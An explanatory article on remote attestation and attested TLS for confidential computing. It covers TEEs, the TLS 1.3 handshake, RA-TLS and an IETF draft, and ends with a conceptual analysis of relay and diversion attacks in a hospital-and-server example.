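# Remote attestation and attested TLS: can a session be bound to a specific trusted machine?

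## What remote attestation proves and what TLS proves

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed proof of its hardware and the software it runs. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic and lets a browser check whose site it has reached. Attested TLS combines the two, so that someone sending data can check both the name of the service and the machine that will decrypt the data. Most of the interest in it comes from confidential computing, which means running software on someone else's computers in a way that prevents their owner from reading the data it handles.

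In this example, the client is a program that a hospital uses to send patient records out for analysis. The intended server belongs to Halden, an invented company that provides the analysis at halden.example and runs its software on machines rented from a cloud operator. The attacker wants to read the records and can redirect the hospital's connection to a different address. The attacker also owns a machine, possibly the same model as the ones Halden rents.

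### The protected machine

The cloud operator can read everything on an ordinary rented machine, because the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can access the memory of each, and so can any administrator who controls it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and code the hardware shields from the machine's operator. *Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, says this protection holds even against a malicious administrator, because software outside the TEE cannot see inside it while it runs and its contents never leave the processor unencrypted.

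Some TEEs protect only selected pieces of a program, and the programmer then has to cut the program into a protected and an unprotected part. A confidential virtual machine protects an entire virtual machine, operating system included, so existing software can move in as it is. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, give this as the main attraction of the approach. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP; Arm and the Chinese chip maker Hygon have their own. The two big ones differ in their parts more than in their logic. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working draft that argues against one family of attested TLS designs, set the parts side by side:

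| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Protected virtual machine | Trust domain | SNP guest |
| What enforces the protection | Processor and the TDX Module | Processor, the AMD secure processor and its firmware |
| What signs the evidence | TD Quoting Enclave | Firmware of the AMD secure processor |
| Attestation key | The Quoting Enclave's attestation key | VCEK or VLEK |

Leaving aside physical attacks on the chips, the protection works against the cloud operator's staff and against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. It does not protect against Halden's own software. A program that copies every record to an open log will still do so inside a TEE, and the hardware will shield the program while it does. The hospital therefore needs remote attestation to find out which program is running in the TEE. The protection also does not cover requests on their way to the machine.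 Gu and colleagues note that these may pass through gateways and load balancers before they reach the application.

### One attestation, step by step

The field takes its vocabulary from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, which defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send a patient's record. One computer can hold several of these roles at once. In the example, the attester is Halden's confidential virtual machine together with the platform under it. The relying party is the hospital's client, and the verifier may be a separate service or a library inside the client.

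The client first sends the server an attestation nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The nonce serves only to show that the evidence is recent. Evidence is a signed file, so without a nonce, anyone with an old copy could present it again months later, after the software had changed. Evidence that contains the nonce must have been signed after the client chose the nonce.

The platform has a measurement of the software, which is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the input changes. Measurement often happens in layers. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the operating system kernel. Each stage records the measurement of the next, and a stage must have no way to alter the record about itself. Otherwise a tampered kernel could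 report the hash of a clean one.

Next, the software inside the TEE requests evidence from the platform and supplies a value of its choice, which goes into a field that AMD calls REPORT_DATA. In the simplest case, this value is the client's nonce. The platform then combines the report data with the measurement and details of its configuration and security version, and signs the result with the attestation key. The Quoting Enclave does the signing on Intel's platform, and the secure processor's firmware does it on AMD's. Sardar and colleagues add that AMD's firmware derives one such key, the VCEK, from secrets unique to the chip and a version number for the platform's trusted components.

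A signature proves nothing to someone who does not know the key, so the hardware maker issues a certificate for the public half of the attestation key. Birkholz and colleagues call such a statement an endorsement and the maker an endorser, and give the example of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the hardware.

The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel or AMD, checks the signature on the evidence, checks that the nonce is the one the client sent, and compares the measurement with reference values, which are hashes of software the hospital is willing to accept. Those values may come from Halden or from anyone who has inspected the published program and rebuilt it. The policy may also restrict configuration or versions, for instance by refusing firmware with a known vulnerability. The verifier outputs an attestation result, and the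 client applies its own rules to that result.

RFC 9334 describes two models for passing evidence to a verifier. In the background-check model, the attester sends evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends evidence to the verifier first and then presents the result to relying parties. The passport model is convenient for a busy server, which can present one result many times. However, a reused result cannot contain a fresh nonce from every client, so clients must check its age by other means.

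If every check passes, the hospital may conclude that a genuine TDX or SEV-SNP machine was running software with the expected hash at some moment after the client chose its nonce, and that this software supplied the value in the report data. The hospital does not learn who operates the machine or which machine it is. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an appraisal policy may be specific only to the manufacturer, in which case every machine by that maker with the right measurements passes. An attacker can buy such a machine and install Halden's published software on it. A verifier can narrow its trust to a particular device by including that device's key in its list of trusted keys. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering this because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a machine on one's own premises carries different risks from a stranger's.

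Every design for attested TLS uses the report data field, which the hardware signs without interpreting. AMD's firmware copies in whatever the software supplies, whether that is a nonce, a hash of a public key or random bytes. If the software supplies a hash of a public key, the signature shows that this software supplied it, but not that the private key is in the TEE or that it is nowhere else. Sardar and colleagues similarly point out that valid evidence can authenticate a value without attesting how the software generated the key or how good its random numbers were.

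A verifier needs the measurement to interpret the field. If they have read Halden's program, they know that it always generates a fresh key inside the TEE, never exports it, and reports only that key's hash. When the measured hash matches that program, they can trust that the reported value is the hash of such a key. This conclusion depends on the program's behavior and on nobody having extracted the key while the program was running.

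### A TLS 1.3 handshake, message by message

Without attestation, the hospital's client connects to halden.example over ordinary TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC 9846), a minor revision of RFC 8446, sets out the rules for this connection. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) gives its date as July 2026.

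The client sends a ClientHello containing a random number, a list of algorithms it can use, and a key share. To make the key share, the client picks a secret number x and computes g^x, where g is a fixed public element of a mathematical group. Computing g^x from x is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from g^x. After this message the client has x, but no shared key exists yet.

In this Diffie-Hellman exchange, the server picks its own secret y and answers with a ServerHello that contains the key share g^y. The client computes (g^y)^x and the server computes (g^x)^y, which both equal g^xy. An eavesdropper who has copied g^x and g^y cannot compute g^xy. Newer key exchange methods use a different formula, and the rules in RFC 9846 are broad enough to include them. The RFC also forbids reusing a key share from one connection in another.

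Both sides derive the handshake traffic keys, one for each direction, from g^xy and a hash of the two hello messages, and everything after the ServerHello is encrypted. At this point the client has no assurance about who is on the other side. An attacker could have intercepted the ClientHello and answered with their own share, g^a, in which case the client would now share a valid secret with the attacker.

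The server authenticates itself in the next messages. It sends further settings in EncryptedExtensions, then a Certificate message containing a public key and the name halden.example, signed by a certification authority. The authority issues the certificate after the applicant shows that it controls the name. Because anyone can send a copy of a public certificate, the server also sends CertificateVerify, a signature that proves it holds the matching private key. This private key is the TLS authentication key.

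The signature covers the transcript hash, which is a hash over all handshake messages from the ClientHello through the Certificate. Rescorla specifies the exact input as 64 spaces, the words "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify", a zero byte, and the transcript hash, in that order. The padding prevents an attack on earlier versions of TLS in which an attacker got a server to sign a message whose first 32 bytes the attacker had chosen.

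The hello messages contain the key shares, so the signature also covers g^x and g^y. The attacker who answered with g^a can send a copy of Halden's certificate and get a genuine CertificateVerify by connecting to the real server. But that signature covers a transcript containing g^y, while the client's transcript has g^a in the same place, so the check fails. To succeed, the attacker must sign the client's own transcript, which requires Halden's authentication key.

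The server then sends Finished, a message authentication code (a checksum that only someone with the right secret key can compute) over the transcript up to and including CertificateVerify. Its key is derived from the handshake secrets, and hence from g^xy. CertificateVerify has already shown that the holder of the authentication key approved these two key shares, and Finished shows that the sender knows the resulting secret. According to the standard, Finished binds the endpoint's identity to the exchanged keys.

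Once the server has produced its Finished message, both sides can derive the application traffic keys, which protect the records. The client checks the server's messages and replies with its own Finished, and then the hospital's data can be sent. The server may send data right after its own Finished, without waiting for the client's, but it then has no assurance about who is receiving it.

For a full handshake of this kind the derivation comes down to five lines, slightly simplified from Rescorla's diagram:

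```
Early Secret     = HKDF-Extract(0, 0)
Handshake Secret = HKDF-Extract(Derive-Secret(Early Secret, "derived", ""), g^xy)
  handshake traffic secrets   = Derive-Secret(Handshake Secret, label, ClientHello ... ServerHello)
Main Secret      = HKDF-Extract(Derive-Secret(Handshake Secret, "derived", ""), 0)
  application traffic secrets = Derive-Secret(Main Secret, label, ClientHello ... server Finished)
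```

HKDF-Extract mixes a new secret into the current state, and Derive-Secret turns the state into a secret for one transcript and one purpose, which the label names. If the two sides share no earlier key, the inputs to the first line are all zeros, so it contains no secret. Anyone who has seen the ClientHello can then compute whatever TLS derives from the Early Secret and the ClientHello alone, including the early exporter secret. The first secret input is g^xy, in the second line. TLS also derives an ordinary exporter secret from the Main Secret, and an application can use it to obtain values that are secret and unique to the session.

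The application traffic secrets depend on the transcript up to the server's Finished, so they do not exist yet when the server sends its Certificate and CertificateVerify. Neither message can therefore refer to them, which matters for attestation.

The TLS authentication key appears nowhere in the five lines. It signs the transcript and contributes nothing to the encryption. The literature makes this easy to miss, because several papers on attested TLS call it the "ephemeral key" or EK, a phrase that elsewhere in cryptography usually means the Diffie-Hellman values x and y. The keys in play have different owners and different lifetimes:

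| Key | Who makes it | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | The hardware platform | Signs evidence | Many connections |
| TLS authentication key | Halden, or software inside the TEE | Signs CertificateVerify | Usually many connections |
| Diffie-Hellman secrets x and y | The TLS software on each side | Produce g^xy | One handshake |
| Handshake traffic keys | Both sides, from g^xy | Encrypt the rest of the handshake | One handshake |
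| Application traffic keys | Both sides, from g^xy and the transcript | Encrypt the records | One connection |

Someone who steals Halden's authentication key cannot use it to read previously recorded traffic, as long as both sides have erased their x, y and the keys derived from them. They can, however, impersonate Halden in later connections. Rescorla states that TLS gives no security for handshakes that take place after someone has compromised the server's long-term secret. Someone who steals a connection's application traffic keys can read that connection, including everything sent on it later, but cannot use those keys to impersonate Halden in other connections.

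TLS also has a shorter handshake for a client that returns with a key from an earlier connection. The server then sends neither Certificate nor CertificateVerify, and authentication relies on the earlier key instead. Sardar and colleagues analyze only the full handshake because they know of no public specification or implementation of attested TLS that uses the shorter one.

### Two valid proofs, two different machines

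The hospital wants its records to go to Halden, and only into a protected machine running software the hospital has approved. Weinhold and colleagues treat these two requirements as independent decisions. Evidence describes the inside of the TEE, while a certificate identifies who controls the endpoint from the outside. Because a TEE sits in somebody's infrastructure, who controls the endpoint can also affect trust. TLS cannot replace attestation here. *Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi and colleagues, 2024) describes TLS as good for network security but not for endpoint security, under which it lists the endpoint's keys, software and platform.

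A client that checks both the TLS handshake and the attestation evidence still can't tell whether its session ends on the attested machine. Suppose the client completes a handshake with halden.example, sends a nonce, and receives evidence that contains the nonce and the expected measurement. The CertificateVerify signature covers the handshake transcript, including g^x and g^y, but nothing about the hardware. The evidence is signed over the measurement and the nonce, and doesn't include g^x, g^y or the certificate. Since the two signatures share no value that ties them together, they may come from the same machine or from two different ones, and the client's checks succeed either way.

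This can happen without any attacker. Halden might end the TLS connection at a load balancer, an ordinary computer outside the TEE, which decrypts the records and passes them on to the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine answers the attestation request correctly. Both checks succeed, even though the cloud operator could have read every record at the load balancer. TLS permits this. Rescorla requires a device that ends the connection in the middle to have a certificate that the client accepts, and notes that the protocol's security analysis applies only to each connection separately.

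An attacker who has obtained Halden's TLS authentication key can use the same arrangement, with their own computer in the middle forwarding the attestation exchange to the real server. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker forwards it too. Gu and colleagues stress that the victim may notice little, because the genuine service still does the computation and the client can receive the expected answer even though confidentiality has been lost. This undermines confidential computing, where the TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud provider. Weinhold and colleagues observe that if the provider's infrastructure handles the TLS private key, the customer ends up trusting the provider about the validity of attestation.

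If Halden's authentication key has never left the protected machine, and no certification authority has issued a certificate for halden.example to anyone else, the attacker cannot complete the handshake and the two proofs describe the same endpoint. But neither proof, as it stands, lets the client check whether these conditions hold.

RFC 9334 requires protection against an attacker on the path who may "observe, change, or misdirect" evidence, but it leaves the method to individual protocols. For the hospital, the software inside the TEE has to make a statement about this particular connection, and that statement has to be signed with the attestation key. The software can put the statement in the report data field.

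## Putting attestation evidence into the TLS handshake

Designs for attested TLS differ in what the software in the TEE writes into the report data and when the platform signs it. The binding value is the data written there to link the evidence to a connection. It can contain only information that exists at signing, so the timing limits what the evidence can refer to.

Sardar (2025), in *Gaps in Attested TLS Protocols for Confidential Computing*, sorts the designs by whether the platform signs the evidence before the client connects (pre-handshake attestation), during the handshake (intra-handshake attestation) or after it (post-handshake attestation). In the hospital example, a pre-handshake server at Halden might obtain evidence once, at startup, and send the same evidence to every client that day. An intra-handshake server obtains new evidence after the hospital's ClientHello arrives and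 sends it with the certificate. A post-handshake server completes an ordinary handshake and then sends evidence over the encrypted connection.

### What the timing changes

Evidence generated before the connection cannot contain the hospital's nonce, so the hospital can only check the evidence's age, using a timestamp or expiry date. Evidence generated during or after the handshake can include the nonce. Sardar adds that neither pre-handshake nor intra-handshake evidence covers runtime integrity (whether somebody has tampered with the software while it was running). If a connection stays open for days and the hospital wants newer evidence, it has to reconnect or use post-handshake attestation.

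Producing new evidence for every connection takes time. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* gives figures from a company that runs blockchain services in TDX machines. On Google's cloud, one piece of TDX evidence took about 39 milliseconds, and two simultaneous requests took almost twice as long, because a host handles requests from all its protected machines one at a time. At that rate, one host can attest about 25 new connections a second. Checking the evidence took only about 0.5 milliseconds once the client had stored the supporting certificates, and an ordinary TLS handshake took 0.6 milliseconds. A handshake that fast implies almost no network delay, so evidence would add proportionally less time over the internet, but the limit of about 25 connections a second would remain.

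Pre-handshake and intra-handshake attestation add no round trips between client and server, because the evidence travels in messages that TLS sends anyway. The client may still need to contact a separate verifier. Post-handshake attestation adds at least one exchange before a careful client sends its first record. Sardar considers this delay small because it affects only the first request.

The designs also differ in which software they change. Pre-handshake designs can leave the TLS library unchanged. Intra-handshake designs need what Sardar calls invasive changes, which may extend to the key schedule. Post-handshake designs leave TLS alone but require the application to request and check the evidence. In a later comparison, in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, Sardar (2026) marks changes above the TLS layer as necessary for all three. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) disagree. In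 *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, a successor to the intra-handshake draft described below, they say that application code needs at most some configuration. They and Sardar may disagree partly about what counts as a change, since somebody has to tell the client which measurements to accept, whether in a settings file or in code.

A pre-handshake server can sign its own certificate, but then no certification authority vouches for the name halden.example. Alternatively, the TEE can send evidence to an authority when it applies for a certificate. The authority checks the evidence once, and the hospital depends on it to have checked properly. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes how to supply a nonce for this step. The nonce lets the authority confirm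 that the evidence is new, but a hospital that connects months later can't use it to check the machine's present state.

| | Pre-handshake | Intra-handshake | Post-handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the platform signs | Before the client connects | Between the ClientHello and the server's Finished | After the handshake |
| Client's nonce in the evidence | No | Possible | Possible |
| Added client-server round trips | None | None | At least one |
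| New evidence per connection | No | Usually | Usually |
| Changes to TLS software | None | Usually extensive | None |
| Certification authority | Dispensable, but without one nobody vouches for the name | Can vouch for the name | Can vouch for the name |

### RA-TLS

Researchers worked on this problem before confidential virtual machines existed, first using the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys and signs reports on a computer's state. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) reviews these designs. One added an attestation extension to TLS. Armknecht and co-authors proposed a generic protocol, separate from TLS, that combined key exchange with attestation, and later looked for ways around the slowness of frequent attestation. Paverd's Finite State Attestation protocol, which put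 a fingerprint of the TLS key into a TPM attestation, was the closest to later designs.

Knauth and colleagues at Intel did much the same for SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, which shields part of a program, called an enclave. Their design, RA-TLS, is the standard example of pre-handshake attestation. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attesting client applications, still presents RA-TLS as the way to avoid running attestation and key exchange as separate processes, which complicates a protocol and can introduce vulnerabilities.

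Suppose that Halden runs RA-TLS. When its program starts, it generates a new key pair inside the TEE. The private half is the TLS authentication key, and the program never writes it to disk. Knauth and colleagues give several reasons for this: a new key is cheap, a key that nobody stores is less exposed, and the operator cannot bring back an old one by restoring an old copy of the disk. The program then asks the platform for evidence with this binding value:

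```
report data = H(public key)
```

H is a hash function. The program then creates a certificate in X.509, the standard format for web certificates, which allows extra fields called extensions. It puts the public key in the usual field and the evidence in an extension, then signs the certificate with its new private key. Knauth and colleagues put the evidence in the certificate because a new TLS extension would have required modifying every TLS library. Their prototypes worked with unmodified OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS.

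When the hospital connects, the server sends this certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The client then checks:

1. that the signature on the evidence leads back to Intel, and that Intel has revoked none of the keys on the way;
2. that the quoting enclave is genuine and the platform has the necessary security updates;
3. that the hash of the public key in the certificate equals the report data;
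4. that the measurement is one the hospital accepts.

TLS libraries already let an application supply its own certificate check, and most of this work happens there. If a check fails there, the client aborts the handshake. But in Knauth and colleagues' sample code, the application makes the fourth check itself after the handshake. If a programmer leaves it out, the client accepts any genuine enclave, including one that runs the attacker's program.

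The third check joins the two proofs. Real designs use a hash such as SHA-256, but this simplified example treats the public key as a whole number and takes the remainder after division by 9,973. (This would give no protection in practice, because anyone can find another number with the same remainder.) If Halden's public key is 48206317, the remainder is 6808, and the program writes 6808 into the report data. An attacker can copy Halden's evidence into a new certificate with a different key, say 51730094, but the client computes 143 from that key, compares it with 6808 and aborts. If the attacker leaves Halden's public key in the certificate, the third check succeeds, but the attacker cannot sign the handshake without Halden's private key.

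RA-TLS does not use a nonce from the client, so the report data remain 6808 for every connection until the program makes a new key. Knauth and colleagues instead rely on timestamps and short validity periods, and suggest that long-running services replace the key periodically. They also note that when evidence comes with its own supporting documents, an attacker who has broken a platform can attach an outdated revocation list, from before Intel revoked that platform's keys. A client can fetch a current list itself, but a client inside an enclave has no trusted clock and so cannot tell whether a list is current.

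These supporting documents also make the certificate large. Knauth and colleagues report sizes of about 1,100 bytes for a typical web certificate, about 6,200 for one that contains a verification report from Intel's online service, and at least 11,000 for one with everything the client needs to verify the evidence itself. Compression can roughly halve the size, and clients can separately obtain the parts that rarely change.

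The self-signed certificate causes more trouble, because ordinary browsers reject it and no certificate authority has confirmed that its key belongs to halden.example. Knauth and colleagues propose having an authority sign the extended certificate, but Flashbots found this impractical because most authorities will not sign certificates with custom extensions.

Flashbots' current design runs one TLS connection inside another. The outer connection uses a normal certificate from a certificate authority, and the inner one uses a certificate that contains attestation evidence, much as in RA-TLS. In Flashbots' tests, the second handshake added about 0.35 milliseconds, and throughput on a 512-kilobyte transfer fell by 15 percent. The server doesn't have to generate new evidence while a client waits, but the client has no proof that the evidence is recent. Flashbots says it has no solution to this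 yet.

### The client's nonce inside the handshake

An intra-handshake design lets the hospital ask for evidence made for its own connection. The best-documented one is an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (draft-fossati-tls-attestation). The following steps come from revision 09 (Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025). Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues (2026) withdrew the draft in July 2026, but later analyses still refer to it.

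1. The hospital's client opens a session with a verifier, which returns a nonce and a list of the kinds of evidence it understands.
2. The client sends its ClientHello with a new extension, evidence_request, that contains the nonce and the list.
3. The server chooses a kind of evidence from the list. It passes the nonce and an identifier of its TLS authentication key to the attestation service on its own machine, which returns evidence covering both.
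4. The server sends its ServerHello, and names the kind of evidence it chose in EncryptedExtensions.
5. The server sends the evidence in the Certificate message.
6. The server signs the transcript hash with the TLS authentication key and sends the signature in CertificateVerify, followed by Finished.
7. The client forwards the evidence to the verifier, receives the attestation result, and checks the result against its own policy. It verifies CertificateVerify with the key that the evidence names, and only then sends records.

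CertificateVerify works as in ordinary TLS, but the transcript it covers includes the evidence, because the evidence is part of the Certificate message. If the client and server support no common type of evidence, the server ends the connection with an error. A server that doesn't support the extension leaves it out of its answer, as with any unknown extension. The connection is then ordinary TLS, and a client that requires attestation must refuse it.

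The draft has two modes. In combined mode, the server attaches the evidence to a normal certificate from a certificate authority, and the certificate's private key must be the one the TEE protects. In attestation-only mode, evidence replaces the certificate. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend combined mode for regular applications because, with attestation alone, an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a type of hardware could impersonate other machines.

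The draft also allows the passport model, where the server reuses a verifier's result that contains no nonce. Fresh evidence is therefore optional and depends on the client asking for it.

The computation of the report data changed between revisions. In revision 06, Tschofenig (2024) specified three ingredients and hashed them together:

```
binder      = { 1: nonce,
                2: H(public key in the certificate),
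                3: TLS-Early-Exporter("attestation-binder", "", 32) }
report data = H(encode(binder))
```

H is the hash function that client and server have agreed on for the connection. The encode function turns the three values into one string of bytes in a fixed way, so that both sides hash the same input. The outer hash is needed because many platforms leave only 32 to 64 bytes for report data, and the three values can take up more. If the hash has the wrong length for the field, the software shortens or expands it. The server doesn't have to send the binder, since the client knows all three values and can compute it.

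The toy hash shows the difference from RA-TLS. Let the hospital's nonce be 7315, the hash of Halden's public key 6808, as before, and the early exporter value 2940. Joined in that order, they give 731568082940, which leaves a remainder of 4322 when divided by 9,973. On the next connection the nonce is 1886 and the early exporter value 5077. With the same key, the number is 188668085077 and the remainder 7999. A copy of the first evidence therefore fails on the second connection, while under RA-TLS the report data would be 6808 both times.

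In a full handshake, the early exporter contains no secret and depends only on the ClientHello, so it links the evidence to the client's key share g^x, but not to the server's g^y or to g^xy. The draft requires the server to compute it immediately after the ServerHello, which may give the false impression that the server's choices affect it. Sardar lists revision 06 as binding only the nonce and the early exporter, but the revision's text also includes the hash of the key.

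Revision 09 assumes another format, defined in *An EAT-based Key Attestation Token* (Brossard, Fossati and colleagues, 2025). A service inside the TEE issues a token about the TLS authentication key, and the platform signs a second token about the integrity of that service. The client needs both. Tschofenig and colleagues acknowledge that not all platforms support this arrangement. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (IETF, 2026) proposes a simpler one. It puts the public key and the nonce in named fields of the evidence and relies on a protocol such as TLS to prove that the server holds the private key.

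### Sending the nonce in SNI or ALPN

Few TLS libraries support the evidence_request extension, so developers who want to send a nonce without modifying the library have put it in fields that every library already lets applications set.

One such field is the server name indication (SNI), which a client normally uses to state which website it wants, because several sites may share one address. *Attested TLS (aTLS)* documents a protocol from Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, in which the client sets this field to a random nonce. The server obtains evidence that contains the nonce and embeds the evidence in its certificate, as in RA-TLS. The client checks the evidence before it finishes the handshake. When the server wants evidence from the client, it sends its own nonce as the name of an authority in its list of accepted certification authorities.

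According to Sardar, the confidential computing project Cocos AI also used SNI. Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, has since moved the nonce to ALPN, the extension in which a client lists the application protocols it supports, such as HTTP/2. Both products write the nonce and the server's public key into the report data, but not the early exporter.

Sardar calls both uses an abuse of the fields. If the server name is a random number, a gateway can't use it to choose a destination, and a server with several sites can't use it to choose a certificate. Moving the nonce to ALPN frees the server name but puts a random value in a list where intermediaries may expect only known protocols. The choice of field doesn't affect the security of the evidence, because the nonce need not be secret and the client only has to check that the evidence contains it.

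### What holds while the key stays in the TEE

If every check succeeds and Halden's TLS authentication key has never existed outside the TEE, only the software in the TEE could have signed CertificateVerify, so it must have authenticated this particular key exchange. With RA-TLS, the hospital then has a connection authenticated by a TEE running an approved program, though the evidence may be as old as the program's last start. With the draft's nonce, the hospital also knows that the platform signed the evidence after the client asked for it. In combined mode, a certificate authority also certifies that the key belongs to halden.example.

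Tschofenig and colleagues claim less for the cryptography on its own: it guarantees only that the TEE knows the key. Somebody else may know it too. They list three things that the platform or the software has to ensure separately:

- the TEE generated the key;
- the key never leaves the TEE;
- the TLS software is correct and does not leak session keys.

The hospital can check these only by reading the measured program, for example to see whether it has a function that loads a key from outside. If it does, the program may hold a key that Halden also keeps on an ordinary server, and the report data would look no different.

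Halden has practical reasons to want that function. If the key exists only inside the TEE and is lost when the TEE shuts down, an authority has to issue a new certificate at every restart. Flashbots describes the risk of having to restart all instances of a service after a security fix. If the authority is unavailable or limits requests at that point, the whole service stays down. Keeping the key on another machine, where it survives restarts, avoids this, but the hospital can no longer assume that only the TEE could have signed the handshake.

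Keeping the authentication key inside the TEE is also not enough to protect the records. The draft permits the TLS software to run outside the TEE, with only the authentication key inside. For each handshake, the outside software requests a signature from the TEE. The evidence is valid and CertificateVerify is genuine, but the secret y, g^xy and the application traffic keys are in ordinary memory, where the cloud operator can read them. Sheffer and colleagues allow the same arrangement and state that their binding doesn't protect the confidentiality of the TLS main secret in that case. The hospital must therefore establish that the measured program is the one that runs TLS.

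If it does run TLS and the key is safe, the records reach a TEE running approved software. That TEE might not be Halden's, because another machine running the same program can generate its own key and get equally valid evidence for it, which diversion attacks exploit.

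## Diversion attacks and what counts as a machine's identity

The hospital wants its records to reach Halden's machine. "Halden's machine" can mean the computer that answers for halden.example, a computer that Halden or its cloud operator runs, a computer in a particular data centre, one particular chip, any computer running Halden's program, or the computer that holds a particular private key. Normally all six descriptions fit the same computer, so the hospital has no reason to choose between them. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection from the hospital's client to a different machine whose evidence the client also accepts. The attack works when the client has checked one of these descriptions but relies on another.

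### Six meanings of "this machine"

| The machine that... | What shows it | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| answers for a domain name | A certificate for the name and a signature with the matching key | A certification authority |
| a certain provider runs | Usually nothing in the evidence | The provider itself |
| stands in a certain data centre | Nothing in the evidence | The cloud operator |
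| contains one particular chip | The attestation key, if the client knows which chip it belongs to | The hardware maker, for the key; somebody else, for who runs the chip |
| runs certain software | The measurement | The platform, and whoever supplied the reference value |
| holds a certain key | A signature with that key | Whoever signed a certificate or evidence that contains the key |

The domain name and the software have the best proofs, and the two proofs have the same form. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, writes them side by side, with ID for the name and m for the measurement:

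```
certificate = sign(authority's private key,  ID || public long-term key)
evidence    = sign(private attestation key,  m  || public ephemeral key)
```

The double bar joins two pieces of data. Each signature attaches a description to a public key, and both keys are TLS authentication keys. An authority has certified the long-term key, and the software in the TEE generated the ephemeral key for itself. A client that receives only the evidence learns m but nothing about ID.

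A certification authority checks only that the applicant controls the name and doesn't inspect any machines. Halden can install the same certificate on fifty machines, or move the whole service to another cloud, and the client won't notice.

Every machine that runs the same program has the same measurement. The name halden.example isn't part of that program, so Halden's installation has the same measurement as anybody else's.

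"Provider" could mean Halden or the cloud operator that owns the hardware, and the evidence seldom identifies either. The formats have fields for the platform's identifier and the owner's identity, but these typically contain null, according to *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation with the same title. Filling them in would help only partly, because a dishonest operator could still supply the identifier of a machine it has compromised.

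The hospital has even less evidence of the machine's location. Sardar calls the cloud operator the only source of truth about where a machine is, and says the operator also assigns the machine's identifier. He argues that this conflicts with data residency rules, which require data to stay in a certain place, and with data sovereignty rules, which may require it to stay on certain hosts. A hospital that has to obey such rules must trust the operator about the machine's location and identity, although confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

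The chip is a more promising candidate. AMD's VCEK is unique to one processor, so a signature made with it identifies that processor. Intel issues certificates for keys of individual platforms. But the hospital has no list of the chips that Halden uses, so it can't tell whether a genuine chip is in Halden's rack or on the attacker's desk.

The client directly tests only one description of the machine, that it holds a particular key, and does so by checking a signature. Because a key is a number, copies of it can exist on two machines at once, and the client can't tell from the signature which machine made it.

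Designers sometimes combine several of these meanings in one phrase. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, separates who a peer is from what it is. Its example of "what" is an AMD SEV-SNP server running in a known data centre. Evidence can support the claim that the server runs SEV-SNP, but the client has to rely on the operator for the location.

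### The attack, premise by premise

Suppose that Halden uses RA-TLS with a self-signed certificate, or the attestation-only mode of the TLS attestation draft. A diversion attack then has three premises:

1. The client accepts any genuine machine whose evidence contains the approved measurement.
2. The attacker controls such a machine, or has the attestation key of one.
3. The attacker can redirect the client's traffic.

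If all three are true, the client can complete a handshake with the attacker's machine, find nothing wrong, and send it the records.

The client has none of Halden's attestation keys to compare against, so it trusts every chip that Intel and AMD have certified and not revoked. Accepting any computer of the right type is a reasonable choice for a customer who wants to stop worrying about who owns the computer.

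Controlling a machine gives an attacker different powers from holding its attestation key. Someone who rents or buys a TDX machine can run Halden's program on it and get accurate evidence. Someone who has extracted the attestation key, as researchers did from Intel SGX with the Foreshadow attack in 2018, can sign evidence containing any measurement they like, without running Halden's program or using a TEE at all.

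Redirecting a connection takes little effort. An attacker may tamper with DNS or control a router on the path. The cloud operator already decides where packets go inside its own network, and confidential computing treats the operator as a possible attacker.

With a stolen attestation key, the attack on the hospital goes like this:

1. The client sends a ClientHello for halden.example with a new nonce, and the attacker delivers it to a computer of their own.
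2. That computer, which has no protection of any kind, generates a new TLS authentication key.
3. The attacker writes evidence containing Halden's measurement, the client's nonce and the hash of the new public key, and signs it with the stolen attestation key.
4. The computer sends this evidence in its Certificate message and signs CertificateVerify with the new private key.
5. The client follows the certificates back to Intel and finds no revocation. The nonce, the measurement and the key hash all match, and the handshake signature is valid.
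6. The client sends the records, and the attacker reads them.

The nonce doesn't help, because the attacker receives it before signing the evidence. Linking the evidence to the session doesn't help either, because the session does end at the machine that produced the evidence. Only the measurement in the evidence is false, and the client can't detect this. In a relay attack, by contrast, the evidence is true but describes a machine other than the one where the session ends.

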